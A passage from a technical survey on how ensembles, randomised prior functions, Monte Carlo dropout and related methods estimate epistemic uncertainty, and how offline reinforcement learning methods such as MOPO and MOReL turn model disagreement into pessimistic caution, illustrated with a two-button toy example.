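Training compensates for errors in the prior function p_k where there are data. Elsewhere, p_k still influences the prediction, so members with different prior functions tend to disagree.

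For one member of the two-button example, suppose the noisy rewards average 0.80 and the random prior line is 0.6 − 0.4·x. To match the rewards at green, the trainable line has to add 0.2. With the benchmark's settings, weight decay counts as much as one data point against four, so training adds only four-fifths of that and the member predicts 0.76 for green. Weight decay also pulls the trainable slope to zero, but the prior line keeps its slope of −0.4, so the member predicts 0.36 for red. Osband and colleagues (2018) prove that in a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior, each member is an exact draw from the posterior. In the example, the members' predictions therefore have the posterior's standard deviations of 0.11 for green and 0.27 for red.

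The proof does not extend to deep networks, where f_k generalises to red in its own way, so the evidence there is experimental. On a family of chain tasks in which one policy out of 2^N earns the reward, only the agent with added prior functions scaled to long chains. Agents with bootstrapping alone, or with a penalty that pulled each network towards its own random start, did not. The successful agent's results depended on the scale of its prior functions. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a small scale left the agent doing nothing, and at a large scale the prior functions' influence took longer to train away.

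The method takes as much computation as an ensemble, plus a prediction from each untrained network. Osband and colleagues (2018) left open which prior functions suit reinforcement learning, which is the main question for a pessimist. A randomly drawn network may value an untried action a little too low or a little too high, but it is very unlikely to predict that reward will stop for good after one specific event. A designer could write that prediction into some of the p_k by hand, and data in which the event never happens would not train it away. But the designer would then have to specify the event, which Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not require.

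### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network at every training step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Normally all units are on at prediction time. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random during prediction, runs the same input through the network T times, and treats the T outputs as predictions from T models.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, justified this by variational inference, which picks the member of a manageable family of distributions that is closest to the posterior. Their family consists of networks whose weight matrices have randomly chosen columns set to zero, which is what switching off units does. The distance to the posterior yields an objective with two terms, one for how badly the thinned networks fit the data and one for how far the distribution is from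 the prior. They estimate the first term with one random mask for each data point and approximate the second by a penalty on squared weights. The result is the usual objective of dropout training with weight decay, so by this argument anyone who has trained a network in this way has already fitted an approximate posterior. The predictive variance is

1/τ + (variance of the T outputs)

where 1/τ is the variance of the noise.

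Training takes no more computation than for one network. Gal and Ghahramani note that the T runs can happen at the same time, so prediction need not take longer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that limited hardware may prevent this, making the method clearly slower than a single prediction.

To get a world-model from dropout, an agent has to use the same mask throughout an imagined future. If it redraws the mask at every step, the red button's average reward in that future will change from one press to the next, which no single world-model in the set predicts.

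#### The dispute about dropout's spread

Osband and colleagues (2016) reported that dropout gave jagged samples on their 20-point regression and almost no uncertainty where there were data. They conceded that dropout might still approximate the posterior that Gal and Ghahramani had in mind. In a separate note that year, Osband argued that dropout estimates risk, the randomness that remains once the hypothesis is known, rather than uncertainty. *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensembles in Multi-output Regression Task* (Yang and Yee, 2023) summarises that note.

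Osband and colleagues (2018) put the objection as a lemma. If the loss, the penalty and the dropout rate stay fixed, training on several copies of the same dataset gives the same dropout distribution as training on one copy. Dropout therefore cannot tell whether it has seen a set of results once or a thousand times. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, but they also work out a simple case that matches the two-button example. Build the line as a sum of ten smaller lines, each of which dropout keeps with probability s. The predictions for green then have

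standard deviation = mean × √((1 − s) / (10·s))

With s = 0.5 and no weight decay, the mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.22. With s = 0.9, they are 0.74 and 0.08. The number of presses does not appear in the formula, so 400 presses that average 0.75 give the same standard deviation as four presses with that average. With the same increase in presses, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls from 0.11 to 0.012. Adjusting the weight decay does not help, because it scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

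Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) concede in *Concrete Dropout* that a fixed dropout rate is degenerate, because the network can then reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights. They say the rate has to fall to zero as data accumulate, and their method learns it during training. Gradient descent cannot handle the all-or-nothing switching of units, so they replace it with a smooth approximation. A term in the objective pushes the rate towards one half, and this term weakens as the dataset grows. On noisy points from a straight line, the uncertainty about the model fell steadily as the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, and the learned rates fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4.

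Osband and colleagues (2018) answered that the learned rate improves the approximation in the limit but does not guarantee how fast the approximation converges or how close it is to exact inference. Later work mostly concerns how much tuning the method needs. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, say that the quality of the estimates depends on parameters that users must calibrate. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that the results were unstable when the dropout rate, training length or network size changed, and added that users have no way to state a prior.

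For a pessimist, a spread that never shrinks mostly reduces performance, because the agent keeps doubting things it should know by now. A spread that is too small at red is more dangerous. In the example, no data counteract weight decay, so it pulls the slopes of all ten small lines to zero. Red then gets exactly green's value whichever lines a mask keeps, and no number of runs will produce a model in which red is worse. Real networks are not linear and can behave better. When Gal and Ghahramani extended a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond its last training point, dropout's predictions were absurd, but its uncertainty about them was high. But *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) compared dropout with two Bayesian methods on simple regressions and found that its uncertainty was sometimes lower away from the data than near them, the opposite of what the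 Bayesian methods gave.

### Variational, Laplace and last-layer methods

Other methods approximate the posterior with a formula and draw weights from it. The usual variational method trains a separate mean and variance for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters and slows training. The Laplace approximation takes a trained network, centres a normal distribution on its weights, and sets the width by how sharply the loss rises around them. In the two-button example, both methods recover the exact posterior because it is normal and a and b are independent in it. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that in deep networks such methods usually describe a single basin and therefore understate the uncertainty.

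Variational estimates of returns can also fail to carry uncertainty from one state back to an earlier one. If one state always leads to another without any reward, and the agent is unsure what the second state is worth, it should be equally unsure about the first. Osband and colleagues (2018) show that the usual squared-error training, with independent draws for the two states, gives the first state zero uncertainty. Their ensembles avoid this because each member learns from its own estimate of the second state.

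Last-layer methods apply the Bayesian treatment only to the output layer. They take little compute, and the Laplace version needs no retraining, but they treat the trunk's features as certain. In the trunk example with t = 0.1, a last-layer posterior gives red a standard deviation of 0.11, far below the exact 0.27. Methods that imitate full ensembles with less compute can lose diversity for a similar reason. In BatchEnsemble, for example, all members share a common set of weights, and each member modifies them with only two small vectors per layer. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding that these members compute almost the same function.

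### What the members share

The members in all these methods normally share an architecture and an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) points out that the spread therefore leaves out how predictions would change with a different architecture. If no network of the chosen form can represent ruin after red, adding members will not produce one that does.

Starting every member from the same pretrained weights can remove even more of the variety. Developers often take a network that has already learned from a large general dataset and train it further on their own task, so only any new layers they add start with random weights. If all five members of the two-button ensemble start with the same pretrained slope of 0.1, all five value red at 0.85, even if they see the data in different orders. Resampling would move a member's values for green and red up or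 down together, but every member would still value red exactly 0.1 above green. Unless otherwise noted, members in the table do not start from common pretrained weights.

| Method | What varies between members | What all members share, besides architecture and optimiser | Training cost | Prediction cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | The full dataset | M networks | M runs |
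| Bootstrapped ensemble | Starting weights, resampled data | The pool that the resamples come from | M networks | M runs |
| Cross-validation folds | Starting weights, which part of the data is missing | Most of the data (any two of five folds share 60%) | One network per fold | One run per fold |
| Bootstrapped heads, Atari version | Starting weights of each head, each head's own forecasts of later reward | Trunk, full dataset | Under 20% more time than one network, for ten heads | One trunk run and K small heads |
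| Randomised prior functions | Starting weights, perturbed data, fixed prior function | The underlying data, the distribution of prior functions | K networks | K trained and K untrained runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are off | One set of trained weights, full dataset, usually a fixed dropout rate | One network | T runs |
| Variational | Random draw of the weights | One fitted distribution, full dataset | One network with twice the parameters | One run per draw |
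| Last-layer Laplace | Random draw of the output weights | Trunk (often pretrained), full dataset | One network and a curvature calculation | One trunk run and a cheap last step |

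## What disagreement between the models measures

In the two-button regression, an ensemble with randomised prior functions had exactly the same spread in its predictions for the red button as the Bayesian posterior. The spread of a plain deep ensemble depended on how widely the engineer had scattered the starting weights. Whether an ensemble's spread equals a posterior's therefore depends on the training procedure, and theorists have worked out what the ensemble's spread equals in several simple settings.

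### When each member is an exact posterior draw

Take a linear model y = Xw + noise. Each row of X holds the features of one data point, w is the vector of weights, and the noise has variance σ². The prior gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The posterior is then normal, with

mean = H⁻¹Xᵀy/σ² and covariance = H⁻¹, where H = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ².

To make one ensemble member, draw a starting point w₀ from the prior, add fresh random noise ε of variance σ² to the targets, and find the weights that minimise

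‖Xw − (y + ε)‖²/(2σ²) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2τ²).

The second term is a form of weight decay that pulls each member towards its own starting point instead of towards zero. The minimum is at

w = H⁻¹[Xᵀ(y + ε)/σ² + w₀/τ²].

Both ε and w₀ have mean zero, so the mean of w is the posterior mean. The random part of the bracket has covariance XᵀX/σ² + I/τ², which is H, so the covariance of w is H⁻¹·H·H⁻¹ = H⁻¹, the posterior covariance. A normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so each member is an independent draw from the posterior. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) calls this method "sample-then-optimise" and traces it to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

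The noise on the targets and the prior draw each contribute part of the spread between members. *Subspace Splitting Fast Sampling from Gaussian Posterior Distributions of Linear Inverse Problems* (2025) describes a similar division of the posterior's uncertainty into a part from the likelihood and a part from the prior. In the two-button example with four green presses, a member's value for green is four-fifths of the noisy average plus one-fifth of its prior draw. The noise contributes a variance of 4σ²/25 and the prior draw σ²/25, which together give the exact standard deviation of 0.11. Without noise on the targets, it would be 0.05. The slope that separates red from green has no data, so its spread comes entirely from the prior draw.

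Ordinary deep ensembles use neither ingredient. Adding both would still not give exact draws from the posterior, because a deep network is not linear in its weights. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) says the approximation "may be very crude" for neural networks.

### The case for deep ensembles

Defenders of deep ensembles usually cite their practical success and the shape of the training loss. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, summarise the argument by Fort and colleagues and by Wilson and Izmailov (2020) that ensemble members reach different modes, or basins, of the posterior and can serve as high-quality samples from it.

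The argument gives a reason to prefer an ensemble to a single-mode approximation, but a pessimistic agent needs more than a variety of models. All the modes fit the data about equally well. Two modes that differ only in whether they predict ruin after red have the same training loss, so the starting weights and the optimiser determine how often training finds the one that predicts ruin.

Jain and Bates add a frequentist defence, based on how much predictions would vary with a different dataset or training run. They use the mutual-information score, the usual measure of disagreement for classifiers. It equals the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and an event with probability 0.9 or 0.1 has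 0.325. If half the members give red a 0.9 chance of paying and half give it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If every member gives 0.5, the score is zero, although the payment is just as hard to predict.

For n data points, Jain and Bates show that the true Bayesian score is approximately

(1/2n) × Σ_k σ_k²/p_k,

where p_k is the true probability of class k and σ_k²/n is the sampling variance of its estimate. The score therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A bootstrap that reweights the data at random gives a score with the same leading term, so the ratio of the two scores tends to 1.

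They then split the bootstrap score into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. A deep ensemble estimates only the seed part. To compare the parts, they trained ten networks on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions, or four and four for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs. The two ratios in the table are slopes of lines fitted to the test points.

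| Task | Reweighting part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble's score ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble score and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture the seed part, which is the larger part of an asymptotically correct estimator. But their theorem relating the bootstrap score to the Bayesian one assumes that the model class contains the truth and that enough data would identify the weights uniquely. Under those assumptions, a large dataset has one best fit, training reaches it from every seed, and the seed part is zero. Since the seed part was the larger one in the experiments, the networks were not in the regime where the theorem relates the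 two scores. Jain and Bates themselves call identifiability "tenuous" for deep networks.

Identifiability also fails in the case that matters most to a pessimist, when the class contains both μ and μ_E, because no data from before E can distinguish them. The 1/n law therefore applies only to uncertainty that more data of the same kind will resolve.

### Starting weights in place of a prior

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives the spread of a linear ensemble whose starting weights do not come from the prior. The model has more weights than data points, and the targets have no noise. Each member starts with weights drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation α and follows gradient descent, in infinitely small steps, until it fits the data exactly.

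The gradient of the squared error is always a combination of the data rows. Training therefore never moves the weights in any direction perpendicular to all the data, and in those directions they keep their starting values. Write P_N for the projection onto these directions. At a query x, an input for which the agent wants a prediction, the variances are

ensemble: α²‖P_N x‖²

posterior with prior standard deviation τ: τ²‖P_N x‖²

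A model with two parameters and one data point shows the difference. Suppose a green press gave a reward of 0.75. With f = a + b·x, the features are (1, 0) for green and (1, 1) for red. Every member ends with a = 0.75 and keeps its starting b. The projection removes the first coordinate, so red becomes (0, 1), which has length 1. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the standard deviation for red is 0.1 under the ensemble and 1 under the posterior.

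Both distributions centre on 0.75. The value of red is below 0.5 in 0.6% of ensemble members and 40% of posterior draws. In a set of five, the chance that at least one value is below 0.5 is 3% for the ensemble and 92% for the posterior. A pessimist choosing between red and a safe option worth 0.5 would therefore usually choose red with the ensemble and the safe option with the posterior.

The ensemble can also overstate uncertainty. If the designer already knew the true weights, there would be no epistemic uncertainty, but the ensemble members would still vary by whatever amount α produced. Young tested the formula with 20 data points, 60 weights and 256 members, varying α over two and a half orders of magnitude. The measured variance differed from the formula's prediction by a median of 1.9%, and it matched the true posterior variance only where α equaled τ.

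The theorem supports a narrower claim than Young's conclusion that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure and not epistemic uncertainty. The factor ‖P_N x‖² is the same in both formulas, so this ensemble ranks queries in the right order and assigns no false uncertainty to green. Its only error is the common factor (α/τ)². In the example, multiplying the ensemble's standard deviation by ten would correct it everywhere, but the designer would have to know τ to choose ten. The theorem also leaves out noise, weight decay and early stopping. In a deep network, training changes the features, so no fixed projection separates what the data determine from what they do not.

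#### An example in which all doubt disappears

Young's other result concerns predictors trained on a very large number of simulated datasets to turn any dataset into a prediction. In the example, a hidden fair coin J decides whether a label in region 1 equals 1 with probability 0.1 or 0.9. The training data in each dataset all come from region 0, where labels are fair coin flips whatever J is, but the query is in region 1. The data contain no information about J, so the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats for a dataset of any size.

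The disagreement score of an ensemble of eight small networks fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000. Longer training brings every member closer to predicting 0.5, which minimises the average loss over all the simulated datasets. If the members were faithful posterior draws, each would predict 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the ensemble would score 0.368.

The forecast of 0.5 is the exact Bayesian average, but a pessimist who takes the minimum over members also gets 0.5, although the worse hypothesis gives 0.1. If several networks were trained in this way on simulated button machines drawn from the toy agent's prior, then after one green press that paid 0.5, all of them would converge on the posterior average of 0.80 for red, against 0.75 for green. Adding members would not help, because every member would include World C in its average and none would predict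 its payoff separately.

The proof requires this kind of training. An ensemble trained only once, on a single dataset, receives no training signal in region 1, so its members need not agree there. Young treats collapse and leftover starting noise as two extremes, with practical ensembles somewhere between them.

The example also conflicts with a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. More data from region 0 never removes it, but ten labels from region 1 reduce it to less than 0.007 nats. In another of Young's constructions, increasing the data from 2 to 32 points inside the familiar region raised the uncertainty at a query outside it from 0.0115 to 0.0145. Showing that an ensemble's disagreement shrinks as the dataset grows therefore doesn't show that it measures doubt about untried actions, because the correct amount of doubt about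 those actions may stay constant or grow.

### Variance as sensitivity to network size

Young's linear members share their features and differ in their starting weights. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study the opposite arrangement. In their random-feature models, each member has its own fixed, random hidden units and trains only its output weights, starting from zero. It has more units than there are data points and fits the data exactly.

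The average of infinitely many such members is provably the same function as one infinitely wide member. The variance across members is their expected squared distance from that average, so it equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. Disagreement at red therefore measures how far the prediction for red would move if the engineer kept adding units, not how many different hypotheses about red fit the data.

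The two quantities coincide up to a constant if the features are Gaussian, meaning that each hidden unit is a random function whose values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. With N data points and D units, the variance at a query x is then

r²(x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1).

Here r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that puts a prior directly on functions, and ‖h‖² measures how large and irregular a function must be to fit the targets. Only r²(x) depends on the query, so the ensemble again ranks queries correctly.

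The constant can be far from 1. With 6 data points and 200 units, the divisor is 193. If the targets were themselves a typical draw from the Gaussian process, ‖h‖² would average 6, and the ensemble's standard deviation would be nearly six times too small. With twice as many units, it would be eight times too small. The constant also depends on the targets, which do not affect a Gaussian process's posterior variance once its prior is fixed. If every reward in the data were zero, every member would predict zero everywhere, so the members would not disagree about red or green. The same would happen if every reward were 0.75 and the engineer subtracted the mean before training. The members could therefore all agree after training on a long, uneventful safety record.

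With realistic features, even the ranking can fail. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU unit's responses to enough training points determine its weights and therefore its response to the query, so the independence assumed by the simple formula no longer holds. In an experiment with 6 data points and 200 ReLU units, the ensemble's variance differed substantially from the Gaussian process's variance across the input range.

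The proofs cover regression with little or no weight decay, and they require a condition on the features that exact ReLU units violate but close approximations to them meet. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random-feature models do not fully explain neural networks. But on 12,000 housing records, they found that ensembles of trained networks performed about as well as single networks with the same total number of weights, similar to what Abe and colleagues (2022) had reported for image classifiers.

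### How disagreement shrinks as models grow

If disagreement measures sensitivity to size, it should fall as networks grow. Kirsch (2024) proves a related result in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* for an ensemble of sub-ensembles, each of which averages M networks. As M increases, these averages approach the same limit, so the disagreement between sub-ensembles goes to zero.

In the earlier example, half the networks give red a 0.9 chance of paying and half give it 0.1, and the score is 0.368. If each member is instead a sub-ensemble that averages two such networks drawn at random, the score drops to 0.184, and with four networks per sub-ensemble it drops to 0.087. The networks still disagree as much, but more of their disagreement is now within the sub-ensembles, where the score does not count it. A pessimist that takes the minimum over large sub-ensembles gets a value near 0.5 rather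 than 0.1.

Kirsch trained 24 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in different ways, from 24 groups of one to 2 groups of twelve. Larger groups gave lower mutual-information scores on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike the training data. In a regression on four data points, disagreement also fell as the groups grew to 64 networks, even far from the data.

The proof covers only explicit averages. Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network also averages internally over many sub-networks, so that an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. In ensembles of ten small networks trained to classify handwritten digits, the scores fell on both digits and pictures of clothing as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered most of the disagreement of a separately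 trained ensemble. However, the extraction searched for sub-networks that differed, so it shows that they exist, but not that the wide network averages over them. Kirsch calls the evidence consistent with the hypothesis but not proof.

Kirsch also suggests a link, which he describes as speculative, to the theory of infinitely wide networks. He says these networks converge to one function whatever their starting weights, but this holds only if the starting function is negligible. In that theory a very wide network trains like a linear model, and in Young's linear model the starting function remains wherever the data do not constrain it.

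*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) also found low disagreement in networks that process data arranged as nodes and links. Independently initialized members converged to very similar predictions, even on shifted inputs where their errors grew. On those inputs, the ensemble improved the log-likelihood loss, a measure of how well predicted probabilities match outcomes, by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much higher epistemic uncertainty had a better score.

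A mutual-information score also cannot take every value. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) argues that some combinations of noise and disagreement are impossible when the noise is low. For example, if ten members each make a two-way choice with complete certainty, the score is zero when they all agree and 0.325 when one dissents. No score in between is possible, so the ensemble cannot represent slight doubt.

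#### Measurements on language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured disagreement in 72 comparisons of public language models and in a family of smaller models that they trained. Their measure, the spread, is the average loss of the ensemble's members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. For models with N parameters, the spread was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), with γ between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the family. The spread therefore shrinks gradually, by 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in size.

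They call the spread among the models the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The invisible part is the error that remains after pooling, including mistakes that all members share. In every family they fitted, the invisible part fell faster than the visible part, by about 32% to 53% for a tenfold increase in size. The visible share of the total therefore grew with size, which favours ensembles at large scale. The value of that share depends on an estimate of the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, which nobody knows precisely, but the fitted laws for the spread do not depend on this estimate.

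In the small models, the spread changed little with more training data once training exceeded 25 bytes of text per parameter. Under the 1/n law that Jain and Bates derived, posterior uncertainty would have kept shrinking, so the spread does not behave like the uncertainty of a well-specified Bayesian model. The spread was larger on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, and it declined more slowly for words that were hard to predict.

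Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also put numbers on the cost of shared training. If two copies of a model train together for a fraction s of the run and then continue on differently ordered data, the share of independent spread that they lose is approximately

0.857 × s^0.445.

Models that branch from a shared training run halfway through have 63% less spread than independently trained models, and branching with a tenth of the run left would reduce it by about 82%. Pairs that differ only in LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to otherwise frozen weights, had a quarter to a half of the spread of pairs that branched at the same point and kept training all their weights. Together, these findings imply that adapters branching five-eighths of the way through training have roughly a tenth of the spread of independently trained models. Five adapters fine-tuned on one pretrained model would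 therefore agree far more than five separately trained models.

Adding a training penalty that rewarded diversity did not help, because it raised the spread between members at every model size but made the individual members worse by nearly the same amount. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured pairs and triples of models, some of which differed in training recipe as well as seed, and averaged over text. That average is weak evidence of how the members would differ over the consequences of an action that never occurs in the data.

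### What an exact posterior reports away from the data

The results so far treat the exact posterior as the standard that ensembles fail to meet. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that even an exact posterior can be confident about inputs unlike any in the data. The paper begins with a model class of only two hypotheses, which differ everywhere. Enough data from one region identify the true hypothesis, which removes the uncertainty in every other region too.

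The toy agent would behave this way without world C. Worlds A and B disagree about how often green gives a reward, so if A is true, a hundred green presses nearly eliminate B. The agent would then be almost certain that red always gives a reward of 1, although nobody has pressed it. If the prior also includes C, the same presses leave C with a quarter of A's weight.

An infinitely wide neural network with random weights is a Gaussian process, so D'Angelo and Henning can compute its posterior exactly. The posterior variance at a query is the prior variance there minus a term for what the data explain. How this variance behaves away from the data depends on the kernel, which gives the prior covariance between the values at two inputs.

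The radial basis function (RBF) kernel has the same prior variance everywhere and a covariance that shrinks with distance. If the prior variance is 1 and the agent has one noiseless observation, the posterior variance at a distance of d length scales from that observation is 1 − e^(−d²), which is 0.63 at d = 1 and nearly 1 at d = 3. The agent's uncertainty therefore grows with distance from the data, as a cautious designer would want.

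The prior variance of a ReLU network's kernel differs from place to place, and its covariance does not track the distance between inputs. The extreme case is a ReLU network without bias terms, the constants that each unit normally adds to its input. Multiplying this network's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One noiseless observation at x therefore fixes the prediction at 1,000x, and the exact posterior variance there is zero. Ensemble members that fit the observation would also agree at 1,000x, whatever their starting weights.

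D'Angelo and Henning checked that the infinitely wide case is informative about real networks. On a two-dimensional problem, they sampled the posterior of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate simulation method, and found the same patterns of uncertainty even at moderate widths. Two priors on the weights of the same network both fitted a one-dimensional dataset well but gave very different uncertainty away from the data. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, uncertainty was much lower for at least one picture of clothing than for the most uncertain genuine digit.

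D'Angelo and Henning mostly study small regression problems, in which they assume that the model class contains the truth. The RBF kernel's good behaviour may not carry over to larger problems. They attribute it to the kernel's posterior variance resembling an estimate of where the data are dense, and they expect that estimate to get much worse as the number of input dimensions grows.

They also argue that uncertainty far from the data can conflict with good generalisation. On data with a known periodic pattern, a kernel that assumed the pattern had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The periodic kernel was also confident far outside the data because it extended the pattern there, which is an advantage if the pattern continues. An agent that predicts red's reward well from green's will likewise have little doubt about red, and whether that extrapolation is justified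 depends on its prior.

Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on its prior just as much, since its guarantee depends on the prior weight of μ_E. A network's prior follows from its architecture and the distribution of its weights, and nobody chose either with such a hypothesis in mind. Several methods adjust a network's prior to match a chosen Gaussian process, but D'Angelo and Henning point out that the designer must specify in advance the region of inputs where the two should match. Outside that region, the method does not control the network's prior.

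## How disagreement is turned into caution

Disagreement between models affects an agent's behaviour only when some rule converts it into a lower value for the action they disagree about. Most of these rules come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions in the real environment during training. The usual motivating examples are healthcare and robotics, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

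### Why offline learning needs caution

Most model-based offline methods share a basic procedure, which Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out roughly as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of networks on the dataset to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action.
2. Start from a state in the dataset and let the policy act for k steps inside the learned model. Researchers call this imagined run a rollout, and k is often as small as 1 or 5.
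3. Adjust the policy so that it collects more reward, using a mixture of imagined and recorded steps, then return to step 2.

In step 3 the policy moves towards actions for which the model predicts high reward, including some that only look good because the model is wrong about them. One member of the two-button ensemble predicted 1.00 for red because of its random starting slope, so a policy trained inside that member would press red. An online agent would then receive a real reward and correct the model. An offline agent gets no such correction, and every later step of the rollout starts from the state that the faulty prediction produced.

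The standard test is D4RL, a public collection of datasets. Twelve of them record three simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a hopper and a walker) controlled by policies of different quality. The "random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" from a partly trained one, and "medium-replay" from that policy's training record, while "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

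In the hopper and walker tasks, a fall ends the episode and all further reward, which resembles the event E. But Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) state in the set-up of *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that researchers usually assume the agent already knows the rule for when an episode ends. The benchmark therefore does not test whether an ensemble can anticipate an ending without being given that rule.

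### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) in 2020. It replaces the reward r̂ that the model predicts with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where s is the state, a is the action, u is an estimate of uncertainty and λ is a number that the designer chooses. Suppose u is the standard deviation of the members' predictions. In the five-member ensemble this is 0 for green and 0.24 for red, and both buttons have an average of 0.75. Any positive λ then makes green the better choice. If red's average were 0.95, λ would have to exceed 0.82.

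The penalty is equivalent to assuming the worst case over a set of worlds. These worlds share the learned model's transitions, but their rewards may be up to λu lower than predicted at every state and action. Ni and colleagues describe such penalties as a soft form of robustness.

The shortfall at each step is limited, so a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose one red press gives the same immediate reward as green but raises all later rewards from 0.7 to 1.0. With γ = 0.99, the later gain is worth 0.3 × 99 = 29.7. If the members disagree only about the press itself, the penalty applies once, and with u = 0.24, λ must be more than 120 to prevent the press. Cohen and Hutter's agent would refuse to press red however large the gain, as long as μ_E was in its credible set.

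#### Penalties that measure noise

MOPO's own u does not measure disagreement. In the comparison of penalties that Sims and colleagues give, it is

u(s, a) = max_i ‖Σ_i(s, a)‖_F

where Σ_i is the covariance that member i predicts for the outcome, and ‖·‖_F is the size of that matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A member predicts a large covariance when it expects a noisy outcome, even if all the other members predict exactly the same thing. Two other methods in the comparison do measure disagreement. MOReL uses the largest distance between any two members' mean predictions. MOBILE (Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard deviation of the members' estimates of the return.

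In the two-button regression, every member learns a noise variance of 0.0625 for green. This value is correct, so MOPO would keep penalising green however many times it was pressed. Red has no data, so its predicted noise depends on how the network extrapolates. If weight decay gives red the same noise as green, both buttons get the same penalty, and the members' wide disagreement about red has no effect on the choice between them.

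The simulated robots move almost deterministically, so the noise a network predicts for them probably reflects how badly it fits the data, which is closer to real doubt. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) includes a harder test, a random environment in which an agent must sell a currency holding before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. MOPO scored 64.7 (standard deviation 21.8), against 101.6 for the paper's own method. MOPO's penalty on noise may explain part of this gap, but COMBO, which has no such penalty, scored only 55.0.

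### Ending the rollout where the models disagree

In MOReL (Kidambi et al., 2020), an imagined rollout moves to a halt state with a low reward if two ensemble members' predictions for a state and action differ by more than a threshold. The policy learns to avoid actions that lead there.

Of all these rules, MOReL's comes closest to building μ_E. Here E is the event that the ensemble members disagree by more than the threshold. The modified model is identical to the learned one until E occurs, and then the rollout ends badly. In effect, the designer has added one ruin hypothesis by hand. Because that hypothesis does not compete for posterior weight, harmless experience cannot refute it, whereas such experience would refute the hypothesis that anything new ends reward.

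Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers every event simple enough to compute. MOReL covers only one, and how well it does so depends on the ensemble. If five members start from the same pretrained weights and all value red at 0.85, they agree about red, so red never triggers the halt state. MOReL also has no mentor, so its deployed policy must act even when every option looks bad.

### Taking the minimum or a low-ranked value

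The most direct substitute for the credible set is the ensemble itself. Ni and colleagues write the conservative objective as

max_π min_{m ∈ M} J(π, m)

where J is the expected return and M is a set of models that agree with the data. In practice M is N trained networks, so it contains a model that predicts ruin only if training happened to produce one.

Because the lowest of N values can be very low, some methods use the k-th lowest instead. This ignores the k − 1 models that are worst for the policy, whatever their posterior weight. If the agent draws ten models from the toy posterior, in which world C has a weight of 0.15, C keeps it from pressing red only when at least k of the draws are C. The chance of this is 80% for k = 1, 46% for k = 2 and 1% for k = 5.

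Lin and colleagues replace the single ranked value with a weighted average over a pessimistic subset. Their method, PhyB, works as follows:

1. Train a large pool of models and, in each round of training, draw N = 10 of them at random.
2. For each state and action, compute q_i, the value that the policy can expect from the next state if model i is right.
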